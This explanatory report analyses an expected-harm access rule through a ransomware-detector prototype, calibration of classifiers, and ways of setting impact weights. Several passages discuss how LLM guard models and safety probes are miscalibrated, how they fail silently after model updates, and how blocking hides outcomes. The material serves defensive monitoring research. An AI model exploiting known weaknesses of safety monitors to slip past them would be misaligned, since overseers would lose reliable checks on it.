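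The wrongful blocks came mostly from archiving, backups, compiling and setting up Python environments, all of which touch many files quickly. Whether a 1% rate is tolerable depends on what it is a percentage of. The training data divides activity into windows of about a second. If the rate applies to these windows, an hour of continuous file activity would produce about 36 wrongful blocks. If it applies to whole runs of a program, one backup in a hundred would fail. Either could be a nuisance, because a computer spends the large majority of its running time in a harmless state, as *GuardFS* (2025) observes in describing another ransomware defence.

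### Memory, processor time and rival systems

The prototype used about half of the workstation's 64 GB of memory, and during bursts of file activity it often pushed the processor to 95–100%. Few organisations would accept this on an office laptop. The researchers blame the unoptimised software that collects and processes the kernel traces outside the kernel. Their timings support this explanation, because the whole process takes about 15 milliseconds, while the rule layer takes about 2 microseconds to produce a decision once the measurements are ready. They propose moving the collection into the kernel but haven't yet shown how much memory that would save.

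The paper discusses three alternatives: a hand-written SELinux policy, a detector by Brodzik and colleagues that runs inside the kernel, and a sandbox that runs suspect programs in a virtual machine. It doesn't compare them on the same programs and hardware. Brodzik's detector takes around 115 nanoseconds per event, but that covers only classification, so comparing it with the prototype's 15 milliseconds would be misleading. The rule layer's 2 microseconds is a closer comparison, although the data and machines still differ. Begovic and colleagues call their comparison of the alternatives qualitative and leave a direct one to future work.

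Of the alternatives, the hand-written policy most needed a direct test. It can restrict writing to approved programs without a detector or 32 GB of memory, and it never blocks a program because of a wrong guess. But somebody has to decide in advance about every program that writes files, and most of those programs never encrypt anything. The detector should let an administrator skip writing rules for the programs that don't encrypt, but the tests don't measure how much work this saves.

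### The stated rule and the tested rule

The tests did not use the impact weight. The model's switch turns on when P_enc reaches 0.50, regardless of where the program is writing or what kind of file it is changing. The revised version of the paper gives no value of I for any user, program or folder. The authors list the test scripts, a basic SELinux policy and the raw data for release, but no impact weights. They withhold the trained models and the full rule sets to prevent misuse.

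The notation hides this gap, because the paper uses τ for two different limits. In the statement of the rule, τ is the tolerance for the product P_enc × I. In the experiments, it is a cut-off on P_enc alone, and when the researchers tried several values of τ they were varying this cut-off. What they tested was therefore:

**Permit the action if it is on the whitelist or if P_enc < 0.50; otherwise block it.**

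This is the same as giving every context an equal impact weight, so the payroll archive would get no more protection than the temporary folder. The user, program and folder affected some results, but only through the whitelist.

The main tests could hardly have shown a benefit from impact weights. The model scored ordinary programs at 0.08 or below and encrypting programs at 0.90 or above, so any cut-off between them gives the same decisions. Since each context's cut-off is τ divided by I, one folder's impact weight could be eleven times another's without changing any decision. The weights matter for actions with scores in between, and the wrongful blocks show that such actions sometimes occur.

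A proper test would run the same ambiguous activity in folders of different value, then compare the total loss under the full rule with the loss under the best single cut-off. If nearly all real activity scored below 0.08 or above 0.90, the two rules would perform about equally well, and an organisation could skip estimating impact weights.

### Encryption and harm

The other term is also a problem, because P_enc is the probability that a program is encrypting, whereas the expected-harm rule needs the probability that the action is harmful. When a user encrypted files with OpenSSL or GnuPG, the model gave scores of 0.90 to 0.95, close to the 0.98 and 0.99 it gave to ransomware. These scores are correct, because the user was encrypting. The earlier paper by Begovic and colleagues reports an accuracy of 99.28% on the same kind of question, using traces from work on 39,939 files with equal numbers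 of encryption and other tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often encryption is malicious.

Using the probability of encryption, P_enc, instead of the probability of harm can change the decision. Suppose the detector is 95% sure that a program is encrypting the payroll archive, and that 1% of such encryptions are malicious (an invented figure). The probability of harm is then about 0.95%. Multiplying it by an impact weight of 20 gives 0.19, which is below a tolerance of 1, so the system should permit the action. If the system uses P_enc instead, the product is 19 and it blocks the action.

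One way to repair the formula is to treat I as an average. Begovic and colleagues describe I as the consequence of encryption in the current context, and the average consequence would already include the chance that the encryption is lawful. In the example, I would be one-hundredth of 20, or 0.2, and the product would again be 0.19. This is mathematically sound, but an administrator would have to make the hardest estimate instead of the detector. The administrator would have to judge in advance how likely encryption is to be malicious for each combination of user, program, path and file type, and the system would treat that guess as fixed.

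Another way is to define harm as a breach of policy. An organisation could forbid all encryption except by approved programs in approved places. Any other encryption would then break the policy whatever its purpose, and for a program not on the whitelist, P_enc would be the probability of a violation. This seems to be the best description of the prototype as tested. The whitelist determines which programs may encrypt, much as an access control list would, and the detector identifies when a program is encrypting. The detector is useful because Linux has no "encrypt" permission for an access control list to refer to. But the estimate of what is likely to be malicious comes almost entirely from the people who write the whitelist.

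### One switch for many programs

Each switch applies to the whole encryption_t domain. The policy printed in the paper lets programs in that domain write to files with the label for users' home folders when both switches are off, and it has no condition that identifies a particular process. If the backup tool triggers a wrongful block, a text editor in the same domain also can't save to those files, even if the detector scores the editor close to zero.

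The paper describes a denial as "localized solely to that process's specific context". In SELinux, a context is a label that many processes can share, so a denial also stops other programs in the same domain from writing. The description is correct about programs outside the domain. Databases and backup services are kept outside it so that an attacker who deliberately provokes a block cannot stop them.

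How much this matters depends on how many programs share the domain. For deployment, the paper suggests moving programs into it automatically when they start from places such as the downloads folder, or when a user logs in. The first option might cover a few programs at a time, while the second could cover most of what a person runs. One mistake by the detector could then stop all of that work until the switch is turned off. The experiments would not have revealed this problem, because the researchers attached the detectors to one test program at a time.

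A shared switch also makes the stated rule difficult to apply. The rule may allow writing in one folder but not another at the same moment, while a single switch covering both must allow both or neither. An administrator could solve this by giving valuable files their own label and switch. In the payroll example, the switch for the archive would turn on at 5% and the one for temporary folders at 50%. SELinux supports this because each switch can control a separate set of rules. To protect one program from another's mistakes, the administrator would also need separate domains, each with its own switches, and the number of switches would grow with every combination of domain and file type.

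## The probability: what calibration must deliver

The Linux prototype estimated the probability of encryption, not the probability of harm. Even a detector designed to estimate harm can be unusable in the expected-harm rule, which multiplies the detector's output by the impact weight as if that output were the probability of harm. Many classifiers output scores between 0 and 1 that don't match how often harm occurs.

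### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 are harmful. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) gives a medical example. If a model assigns a group of patients a 70% risk of a heart attack and 60% of them have one, the model overestimates the risk.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Yang and Bi work through an invented cancer test on 100 patients:

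| Patients | Average score | Share with cancer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 10 | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| 10 | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 25 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 6.75 percentage points.

Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of yes/no decisions that are right at a given cut-off. It is also different from ranking. A detector ranks well if it scores harmful actions above harmless ones, whatever the scores are. Suppose a detector gives every harmful action 2% and every harmless action 1%. It ranks them perfectly, but the payroll archive's rule, which blocks at 5%, would let every harmful action through. A detector that gives them 51% and 49% also ranks them perfectly, and is perfectly accurate at a cut-off of 50%, but the archive's rule would block every action.

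Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 1% of all actions are harmful, a detector that gives every action a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

### Why the rule needs more than a ranking

The expected-harm rule needs calibrated probabilities so that one tolerance, τ, can work in every context. The rule's cut-off is τ divided by the impact weight I, so it differs for each impact weight. If there were a single cut-off, a good ranking would be enough, because an administrator could find by trial and error that the cut-off belongs between 1% and 2%, even if the probabilities were wrong. Without calibration, the administrator would have to repeat that trial in every context, including those where harmful actions are too rare to learn from.

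An error of e in the probability becomes an error of I × e in the expected harm. If a detector overestimates by 3 percentage points, the expected harm is 0.06 too high in the temporary folder (I = 2) and 0.6 too high in the archive (I = 20). With a tolerance of 1, the error in the temporary folder will rarely matter, but the error in the archive would block a job whose true probability of harm is 3%, because its expected harm is calculated as 1.2 instead of 0.6.

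I × e is also the most that the error can add to the expected loss. With the exact weights derived earlier (I = H + B and τ = B), wrongly permitting or blocking an action adds the distance between p × I and τ. The error changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between the true probability and the estimate. The true probability is then within e of the cut-off, so p × I is within I × e of τ. To keep the added loss below 1 when I is 1000, the probability must be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point, at least near the cut-off.

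### Base rates

A detector calibrated on one set of actions will be miscalibrated on another if the share of harmful actions, the base rate, is different. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a system that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are right. For two alarms in three to be right, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000.

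Training sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real-world data, because a classifier trained on almost none can score well by labeling everything harmless. For example, Begovic and colleagues discarded non-encrypting traces until the two classes were the same size.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. It is simplest in odds, which are p / (1 − p). Let π₀ be the base rate in the training data and π₁ the base rate in use:

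new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

The odds of harm are the product of the base-rate odds and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears with harmful actions than with harmless ones. The correction divides out the old base-rate odds and multiplies in the new ones. (Elkan's 2001 paper has an equivalent formula.)

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions outputs 0.97. The odds are 0.97 / 0.03, or 32.3, and dividing by the training odds of 1 leaves them unchanged. If one action in 10,000 is harmful in use, the corrected odds are 32.3 / 9,999, or 0.0032, and the probability is about 0.003. With an impact I of 100, the expected harm falls from 97 to about 0.3. If the tolerance is 1, the system should permit the action, although the uncorrected score would have blocked it.

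The correction also shows how good the original scores have to be. These are the scores the same detector must output before the corrected probability reaches a given cut-off:

| Cut-off (τ / I) | Score needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.02% |
| 5% | 99.81% |
| 50% | 99.99% |

All the decisions happen in the last percentage point of the detector's scale, where some detectors can't tell items apart. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model (a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe) that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless items, its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

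The correction needs an estimate of the new base rate, and the result is roughly proportional to it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000, the corrected probability in the example is 3.1%, the expected harm is 3.1, and the system should block the action after all. Few organisations know the share of harmful actions on their systems to within a factor of ten. The share also differs between contexts, and a whitelist raises it by removing legitimate jobs from the actions being scored.

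The formula also assumes that harmful actions in deployment look like those in the training data and differ only in how often they occur. If attackers have changed their methods, the likelihood ratio is wrong too, and adjusting the base rate will not fix it.

### Three ways to repair scores

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert a detector's scores into probabilities without changing the detector. They need a calibration set of actions that the detector did not train on and whose outcomes are known.

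Temperature scaling takes the logarithm of the odds, divides it by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. At T = 2.7 a score of 97% becomes 78%, and at T = 9 it becomes 60%. Since T is the only number to fit, a small calibration set can be enough. But temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't correct for a changed base rate.

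Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number, A, and adds another, B. With A = 1 and B = ln(1/9,999) ≈ −9.2, it is exactly the base-rate correction in the example above. An administrator who fits A and B to a representative sample of live actions shouldn't apply the correction again, because the frequencies in the sample already reflect the base rate.

Isotonic regression fits the curve closest to the observed outcomes without assuming a formula for it. Its only condition is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If a group of actions turns out to be harmful less often than the group scored just below it, the method merges the two and assigns both the harm frequency of the combined group.

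This flexibility is risky when harm is rare. If a calibration set of 10,000 actions contains a single harmful one, isotonic regression will assign zero probability of harm to any action that scores below it. Multiplying zero by any impact weight still gives zero, so the rule would permit those actions however much damage they could do.

No calibration method is best everywhere. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which predicted whether camera-controlled robots would stay safe, isotonic regression worked best for a racing car, and a related method, ENIR, worked best on the other two tasks. Yang and Bi tested decision trees on five data sets from medicine, banking and telecommunications, and isotonic regression gave worse results than no calibration on all five. They seem to have fitted the isotonic curve to the same data that trained the tree, where a tree's scores look better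 than they are, and this may explain much of the poor performance.

### Calibration with unequal costs

Yang and Bi's main proposal is to replace the ECE with an expected calibration cost that weights underestimation and overestimation differently, since underestimating a patient's risk of cancer is usually worse than overestimating it. If each point of underestimation counts five times as much as a point of overestimation, the total for the cancer test rises from 6.75 to 12.75, because the error for the one group whose risk the test underestimated is multiplied by five.

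One way to reduce this cost is to choose T, or A and B, to minimise it. Yang and Bi also designed MetaCal, which trains 100 copies of the classifier on random resamples of the data to get 100 estimates for each case. With costs of five to one, it uses the 84th lowest estimate as the target for each case, then trains a final model to predict these targets. With decision trees, MetaCal had a lower calibration cost than the uncalibrated classifier on all five data sets (0.037 against 0.047 on customer churn, for example). With random forests, it lowered the cost on four data sets but raised it from 0.060 to 0.125 on the fifth, credit-card defaults.

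In the expected-harm rule, this approach would count the severity of a missed harm twice, because the impact weight already reflects it. Suppose a job in the payroll archive has an impact weight of 20. Its 100 probability estimates average 4%, and the 84th is 7%. The average gives a product of 20 × 4% = 0.8, so the system permits the job. MetaCal's target gives 20 × 7% = 1.4, so the system blocks it. Expected loss is proportional to p, so only the average estimate matters to a risk-neutral organisation. One that wants to be more careful can use a pessimistic estimate, as Molloy and colleagues' cautious machine did, but it should then keep the impact weight unchanged.

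*UniGuard* (2026) trains guard models with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence, because a person can review a decision the model is unsure about. This suits a system with escalation, where an underconfident score leads to an unnecessary review, which costs c, while an overconfident one can let a harmful action through without review. The unequal penalty makes less sense where the system can only permit or block.

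### How well guard models are calibrated

Companies use guard models to screen what people send to a chatbot and what the chatbot sends back. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 data sets. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on users' prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on chatbots' responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

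A guard could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the text. One guard's ECE was 3.0% on one chatbot's responses and 30.1% on another's, although each group had only around 50 responses, so much of the gap could be due to chance.

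Later guards are somewhat better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 on seven data sets, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how much better the label "unsafe" explains a text than the label "safe". Five of the results were:

| Guard | Ranking (AUPRC) | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 15.1% |
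| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8% | 65.4% |

AUPRC measures ranking, and the best possible score is 100. Qwen3Guard had the best AUPRC but only middling calibration. The last column may be the most useful for the expected-harm rule, since most text on a real service is harmless. But it overstates the problem, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

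Even the lowest average error, 8.8%, is larger than the archive's cut-off of 5%. The error could be smaller at low probabilities, but these studies don't show whether it is, because they measure confidence in the chosen verdict and not the probability of harm. Suppose a guard scores half its items at 90% unsafe and half at 10%, so it is 90% confident in every verdict. If 80% of the first group is harmful and none of the second, its verdicts are right 80% and 100% of the time. The average is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet both harm probabilities are 10 points too high, and in the archive the rule would block the whole second group, which is harmless.

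*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that a model's calibration error can differ greatly between harmful and harmless items. Hu tested six general-purpose language models, all small or mid-sized and well behind the best of 2026, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. OLMo 2 7B had almost the lowest overall ECE, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

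The studies differ on how much temperature scaling helps. In Hu's test it cut the ECE to between a third and a sixth of its former value. Liu and colleagues saw much smaller gains. Llama Guard's ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and the ECE of the guard that was best calibrated on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The most likely explanation is the choice of calibration set. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the test items and measured the ECE on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of items. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one data set and applied it to all the others. When they repeated the test with 100 examples similar to the target data, the ECE fell further. An organisation should therefore expect to collect its own examples.

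Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no examples. It gives the guard an empty input, here a single space, and rescales all the probabilities so that this input would score 50%. WildGuard had rated the space 99.5% likely to be safe, so the rescaling multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. On the two data sets that contain only harmful prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less. On a data set where 31% of the prompts are harmful, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The method had raised the implied base rate, which helped or hurt depending on the data. The share of harmful items in the study's main data sets ranged from 13% to 100%, so a low ECE on them is weak evidence that a guard would be well calibrated on a service where one item in 10,000 is harmful.

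Better training also improves calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give the same verdict on different wordings of a text. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but the average ECE across all the guards was still 29%.

A detector can also lose its calibration after deployment. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. A small drift in the embeddings, as might follow a model update, made the classifiers no better than guessing, while their confidence in wrong answers approached 100%. This is worse for the expected-harm rule than a detector that stops working, because the rule would keep blocking and permitting actions with no sign that anything had changed.

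### What blocking hides

All these repairs depend on knowing which actions were harmful. Once a system blocks an action, there is usually no way to tell whether it would have caused harm. If the system stops a program at its first write, the next thousand writes don't happen, and the log looks the same whether the program was ransomware or a backup. The known outcomes therefore come only from actions the system permitted.

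The expected-harm rule makes this bias worse where the stakes are high. Outcomes are available for scores up to 50% in the temporary folder, but only up to 5% in the payroll archive. If an administrator pools the outcomes, all the evidence about scores between 5% and 50% comes from places where mistakes do little harm.

Suppose a detector gives a score of 20% to 1,000 actions in temporary folders and to 100 in the archive. Ten actions in each group are harmful, which is 1% of the first and 10% of the second. The system permits the first group and blocks the second, so only the first produces outcomes, and recalibration maps a score of 20% to a 1% chance of harm. If the archive's impact is 20, the product there becomes 20 × 1% = 0.2, and the system starts permitting those actions. The correct product is 20 × 10% = 2, so the system was right to block them.

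Counting every blocked action as harmful does not solve the problem, because it uses the detector's guesses as evidence that they were right. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar flaw in its own experiment, which used one classifier both to block content and to evaluate the result. Any behaviour the classifier mislabels is therefore also missing from the measurements.

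### Audits, shadow mode and appeals

The most direct remedy is a random audit. The system selects some actions at random, including blocked ones, and a person finds out whether they were harmful. The selection can favour high scores as long as the analysis corrects for it. If the system audits one in 100 low-scoring actions and one in two high-scoring ones, each audited low-scoring action counts as 100 and each high-scoring one as 2. If the selection didn't favour high scores, audits of permitted actions would find almost no harmful ones. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a thousand audits would have about a one in ten chance of finding any.

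An audit needs many reviews to estimate a harm rate precisely. If 3 of 100 audited actions are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so it could be above or below the archive's 5%. If 30 of 1,000 are harmful, the range narrows to 2.0–4.3%. At the earlier cost of 2 per review, the smaller audit costs 200 and the larger one 2,000, and either covers only one score range in one context.

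A person can often examine a blocked program to see what it was. A blocked payment is harder to check, because fraud may come to light only when the real cardholder complains about the charge. In such cases the system has to let some suspicious actions through at random and observe the results. With H = 1000, B = 10 and a 3% probability of harm, permitting 50 such actions would cause an expected 1,500 of damage and avoid 485 in wrongful blocks. Investigating 50 blocked programs would cost 100. Random permission therefore makes sense mainly where H is small, and it is least suitable for the archive, where the data is most needed.

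In shadow mode, the detector records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This provides outcomes across the whole range of scores, and it suits the weeks before a launch or a trial of a new detector beside an old one. But it also lets through every harmful action that the detector would have stopped. To observe 100 harmful actions at a base rate of one in 10,000, an organisation has to let a million actions run. If the old system keeps blocking in the meantime, the outcomes of the actions it blocks remain unknown. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a detector that never stops them, so it may perform better in shadow mode than it will once it starts blocking.

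Appeals let people ask for a review when the system blocks their work. They take little reviewer time when few people appeal, and they find the wrongful blocks that users mind most. They are a poor basis for calibration because the appealed blocks aren't a random sample of all blocks. Automated jobs such as nightly backups don't file appeals, and some employees will find a way around the block instead. Suppose a system blocks 1,000 actions, 60 people appeal, and reviewers side with 50 of them. The share of wrongful blocks is then at least 5%, but it could be as high as 99% because nobody reviewed the other 940.

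Escalating actions to a reviewer also produces outcomes to calibrate against. In the earlier example with a perfect reviewer, the system escalated every action with a probability between 0.2% and 80%, so it would collect verdicts over most of the range where calibration matters. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would enter the calibration set.

### Monitoring without outcomes

Because outcomes are expensive, many operators watch the detector's output instead, for instance the share of actions it flags. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) points out that a change in this share has more than one possible cause. The flag rate is

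π × (share of harmful actions flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of harmless actions flagged)

where π is the base rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, harm is very rare, and the flag rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The detector may have started flagging 2% of harmless actions, in which case, at a base rate of one in 10,000, a flagged action is less than 0.5% likely to be harmful. Or an attack may have raised the base rate to 1.1%, in which case the probability is about 51%. The operator should lower the probabilities in the first case and raise them in the second, and the flag rate is the same in both.

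Alarms for changes in the score distribution have a similar weakness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that one such alarm went off falsely 5.4 times as often on mixed production traffic, unless the operator first recalibrated it on representative traffic.

A second model can estimate whether the detector's decisions are right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) developed this method in *CorrectGuard* for services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read what users write, and so rule out ordinary audits. They trained the second model on public data sets and tested it on one it had not seen, repeating this for 13 data sets and three guards. It ranked decisions fairly well by how likely they were to be wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 20.6% at best. The researchers advise against reading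 them as estimates of accuracy.

Such a model therefore can't supply p, but it can help choose which actions to audit. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use correctness estimates in roughly this way in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. Their system treats a change in the estimates as a sign that the traffic has changed, then tries to repair the estimates with a limited number of new labels. It retrains the classifier itself only if that fails. Most of the changes in their tests needed no retraining, though someone still had to supply the labels for each repair.

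## The impact weight: putting a number on what could go wrong

A calibrated detector supplies the probability p in the product p × I. The impact weight I is a judgement about damage, and it matters just as much, since doubling either one doubles the product. Begovic and colleagues published no impact weights for their prototype, so the methods for setting them come from government standards, research on classified documents and recent designs for AI agents.

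### What the number measures

The impact weight is the average damage from harmful actions alone, so the payroll archive keeps its weight of 20 even if nearly every program that writes to it is harmless. (The exact weight for blocking also includes B, the loss from a wrongful block, but the damage is the harder part to estimate.)

Impact depends on both the action and the data, while sensitivity depends only on the data. A public price list isn't sensitive, and reading it does no damage, but changing the prices could cost the company a lot of money.

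Exposure is the number of people or assets that an action reaches. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, make it a separate factor:

Risk = probability of harm × impact × exposure

Suppose an agent is about to send an invoice to 200 customers, and a wrong invoice causes a loss of 5 per customer. The I in the expected-harm rule is impact times exposure, or 5 × 200 = 1,000. Keeping the two factors separate lets an administrator set the loss per customer in advance and the system count the recipients when the agent acts. But if the administrator has already set the impact to 1,000 for a typical mailing of 200, the system will multiply by 200 again and get 200,000. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of people reached, but leaking a password to 200 people is not 200 times as bad as leaking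 it to one thief.

The word "exposure" can mislead. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists it among the common names for probability, and in the car industry's safety standard it means how often or for how long a driver is in a dangerous situation. A designer who included an exposure score from such a scheme in the impact weight would multiply by a probability twice.

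Reversibility is how far someone can undo the action. In the expected-harm rule, it belongs inside the impact weight. If an attacker encrypts the payroll archive but the company has last night's backup, the company loses a day's work and the time it takes to restore the files, so the weight might fall from 20 to 3. Sharma and Shah instead leave reversibility out of the risk formula and use it to choose the response. Their system may, for example, let a reversible action proceed with a warning. This makes sense because a warning is most useful when there is still time to undo the damage. However, a system that lowers the impact weight because of the backup and then also chooses a milder response because of it counts the backup twice.

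### From labels to numbers

US federal agencies rate their unclassified information under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Each type of information gets separate ratings for loss of confidentiality (disclosure), integrity (improper changes or destruction) and availability (disrupted access). A rating is low if the loss would have a "limited" adverse effect, moderate if "serious", and high if "severe or catastrophic". The scheme still seems to be in use, since NIST (2026) released a data set version of its guide to rating common types of information.

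A computer system takes the highest rating of any information on it. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings, rated high for integrity and availability, and routine administrative information, rated low throughout. The system is therefore rated high for integrity. That is reasonable for deciding how well to protect the machine, but an access rule that used it as an impact weight would treat an edit to an office memo as seriously as an edit to the sensor readings. The ratings for types of information are therefore the better source. The availability rating is also useful for estimating B, because if losing access to a system would do severe harm, so would wrongly blocking people from it.

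FIPS 199 provides words, and the rule needs numbers. Khambhammettu, Boulares and colleagues, in *A Framework for Risk Assessment in Access Control Systems*, used 10 for low, 50 for moderate and 100 for high, and left other organisations free to choose differently. They matched each kind of action to one kind of loss: reading affects confidentiality, writing affects integrity and deleting affects availability. They then multiplied the impact by a threat score between 0 and 1. When a user with no clearance asks to read a certain restricted file, the threat is 0.38 and the impact 10, so the risk is 3.8. When the same user asks to write to it, the risk is 19. (The paper rates this file's integrity as high, which would give 38, but 19 fits only a moderate rating.)

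Matching impact to the action improves on a single label per file. How to weight an action such as encryption is less clear, because it both writes new data and destroys the old. The framework allows an action to affect several kinds of loss, but the administrator still has to choose whether to add the impacts or take the highest.

Military classification levels suggest another conversion. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, extend Cheng and colleagues' Fuzzy MLS, which treats each level as an order of magnitude:

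damage = a^level

If a = 10, the damages for Confidential (level 3), Secret (level 4) and Top Secret (level 5) are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If a = 2, they are 8, 16 and 32. A Top Secret leak is therefore 100 times as bad as a Confidential one when a = 10, but four times as bad when a = 2. Neither group measured a, the most important number in the formula, so its value is a guess.

Clark and colleagues also doubt that anyone can know the level exactly, because a document's value to an enemy depends on what the enemy already knows. They replace the single level with a probability distribution. Officials would answer questions such as how confident they are in the level and whether it is more likely to be too high or too low, instead of supplying the distribution's parameters themselves. The system then averages the damage over the distribution, which can give a very different result from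 using the average level. If a document is equally likely to be at level 3 or level 5, its average level is 4, which corresponds to damage of 10,000, but its average damage is (1,000 + 100,000) / 2 = 50,500.

Clark and colleagues also let the level change over time. The target of an air strike is far more sensitive an hour before the strike than an hour after it, while the pilot's name may stay sensitive for years. They offer four templates, in which the level stays constant, changes in steps, falls in a straight line or decays exponentially. A step would suit an interest-rate decision, which is secret until the moment of publication. Because the level is an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. When a document decays from level 5 to level 2.5, its impact weight falls by more than 99%.

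A schedule like this saves people from relabeling thousands of files by hand, but an outdated one can be dangerous. If the commander postpones the strike by a day and nobody updates the schedule, the system will start releasing the target's name before the strike has happened.

The same paper multiplies the risk by a factor between 0 and 1 for each fact about the context, such as the user's location, so adding facts can only lower the risk. Five factors of 0.8 reduce it to about a third. A system that starts monitoring more of the context therefore allows more, unless an administrator lowers the tolerance.

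### Why ranks are not enough

All these schemes produce numbers, but multiplying them makes sense only if they form a ratio scale. Krisper uses a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens to explain why. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature, differences are meaningful too. On a ratio scale, such as weight, ratios are also meaningful, so 20 is ten times as much as 2.

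The expected-harm rule treats a 50% chance of harm in the temporary folder (I = 2) as equal to a 5% chance in the payroll archive (I = 20). That is correct only if harm in the archive would be ten times as bad. The unit doesn't matter, because multiplying both weights and the tolerance by 1,000 changes no decision. But adding 10 to both weights would make them 12 and 30, and no tolerance would then give both the 50% and 5% cut-offs.

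Many organisations rank probability and damage from 1 to 5 and multiply the ranks. Suppose the probability ranks start at 0, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and the damage ranks at $0, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. Here are two invented programs:

| | Probability (rank) | Damage (rank) | Product of ranks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60% (5) | $150 (2) | 10 | $90 |
| Program B | 0.9% (2) | $90,000 (4) | 8 | $810 |

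A rule that blocks at 9 would stop program A and permit program B, although B's expected harm is nine times as large. This happens because each one-point increase in damage rank represents about ten times as much damage.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables that many organisations use to combine ratings of frequency and severity. A typical table, he found, can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a table from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The table rates the first as a medium risk and the second as a high one, although the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week.

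Cox also showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the tables can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Computer security may well have this pattern, as programs A and B do, if suspicious activity is common in temporary folders and rare in the payroll archive.

Using a real probability for p doesn't help if the impact weight I is still only a rank. Security teams can look up two public scores for a software flaw, EPSS and CVSS. EPSS is the probability that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days, and CVSS rates its severity on a scale that goes up to 10. Sophos, a security company, reports that EPSS's creators warn against multiplying the two, because CVSS gives only a ranking. An administrator who rated folders from 1 to 5 and multiplied each rating by the detector's output would make the same mistake.

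FIPS 199 lets agencies mark confidentiality as "not applicable" for public information. If an access control system converts that to an impact of 0, the rule will permit every attempt to read the data, however suspicious. In the power plant example, confidentiality was not applicable to the sensor readings, but the managers still raised the whole system's confidentiality rating to moderate because a breach could reveal how the system worked.

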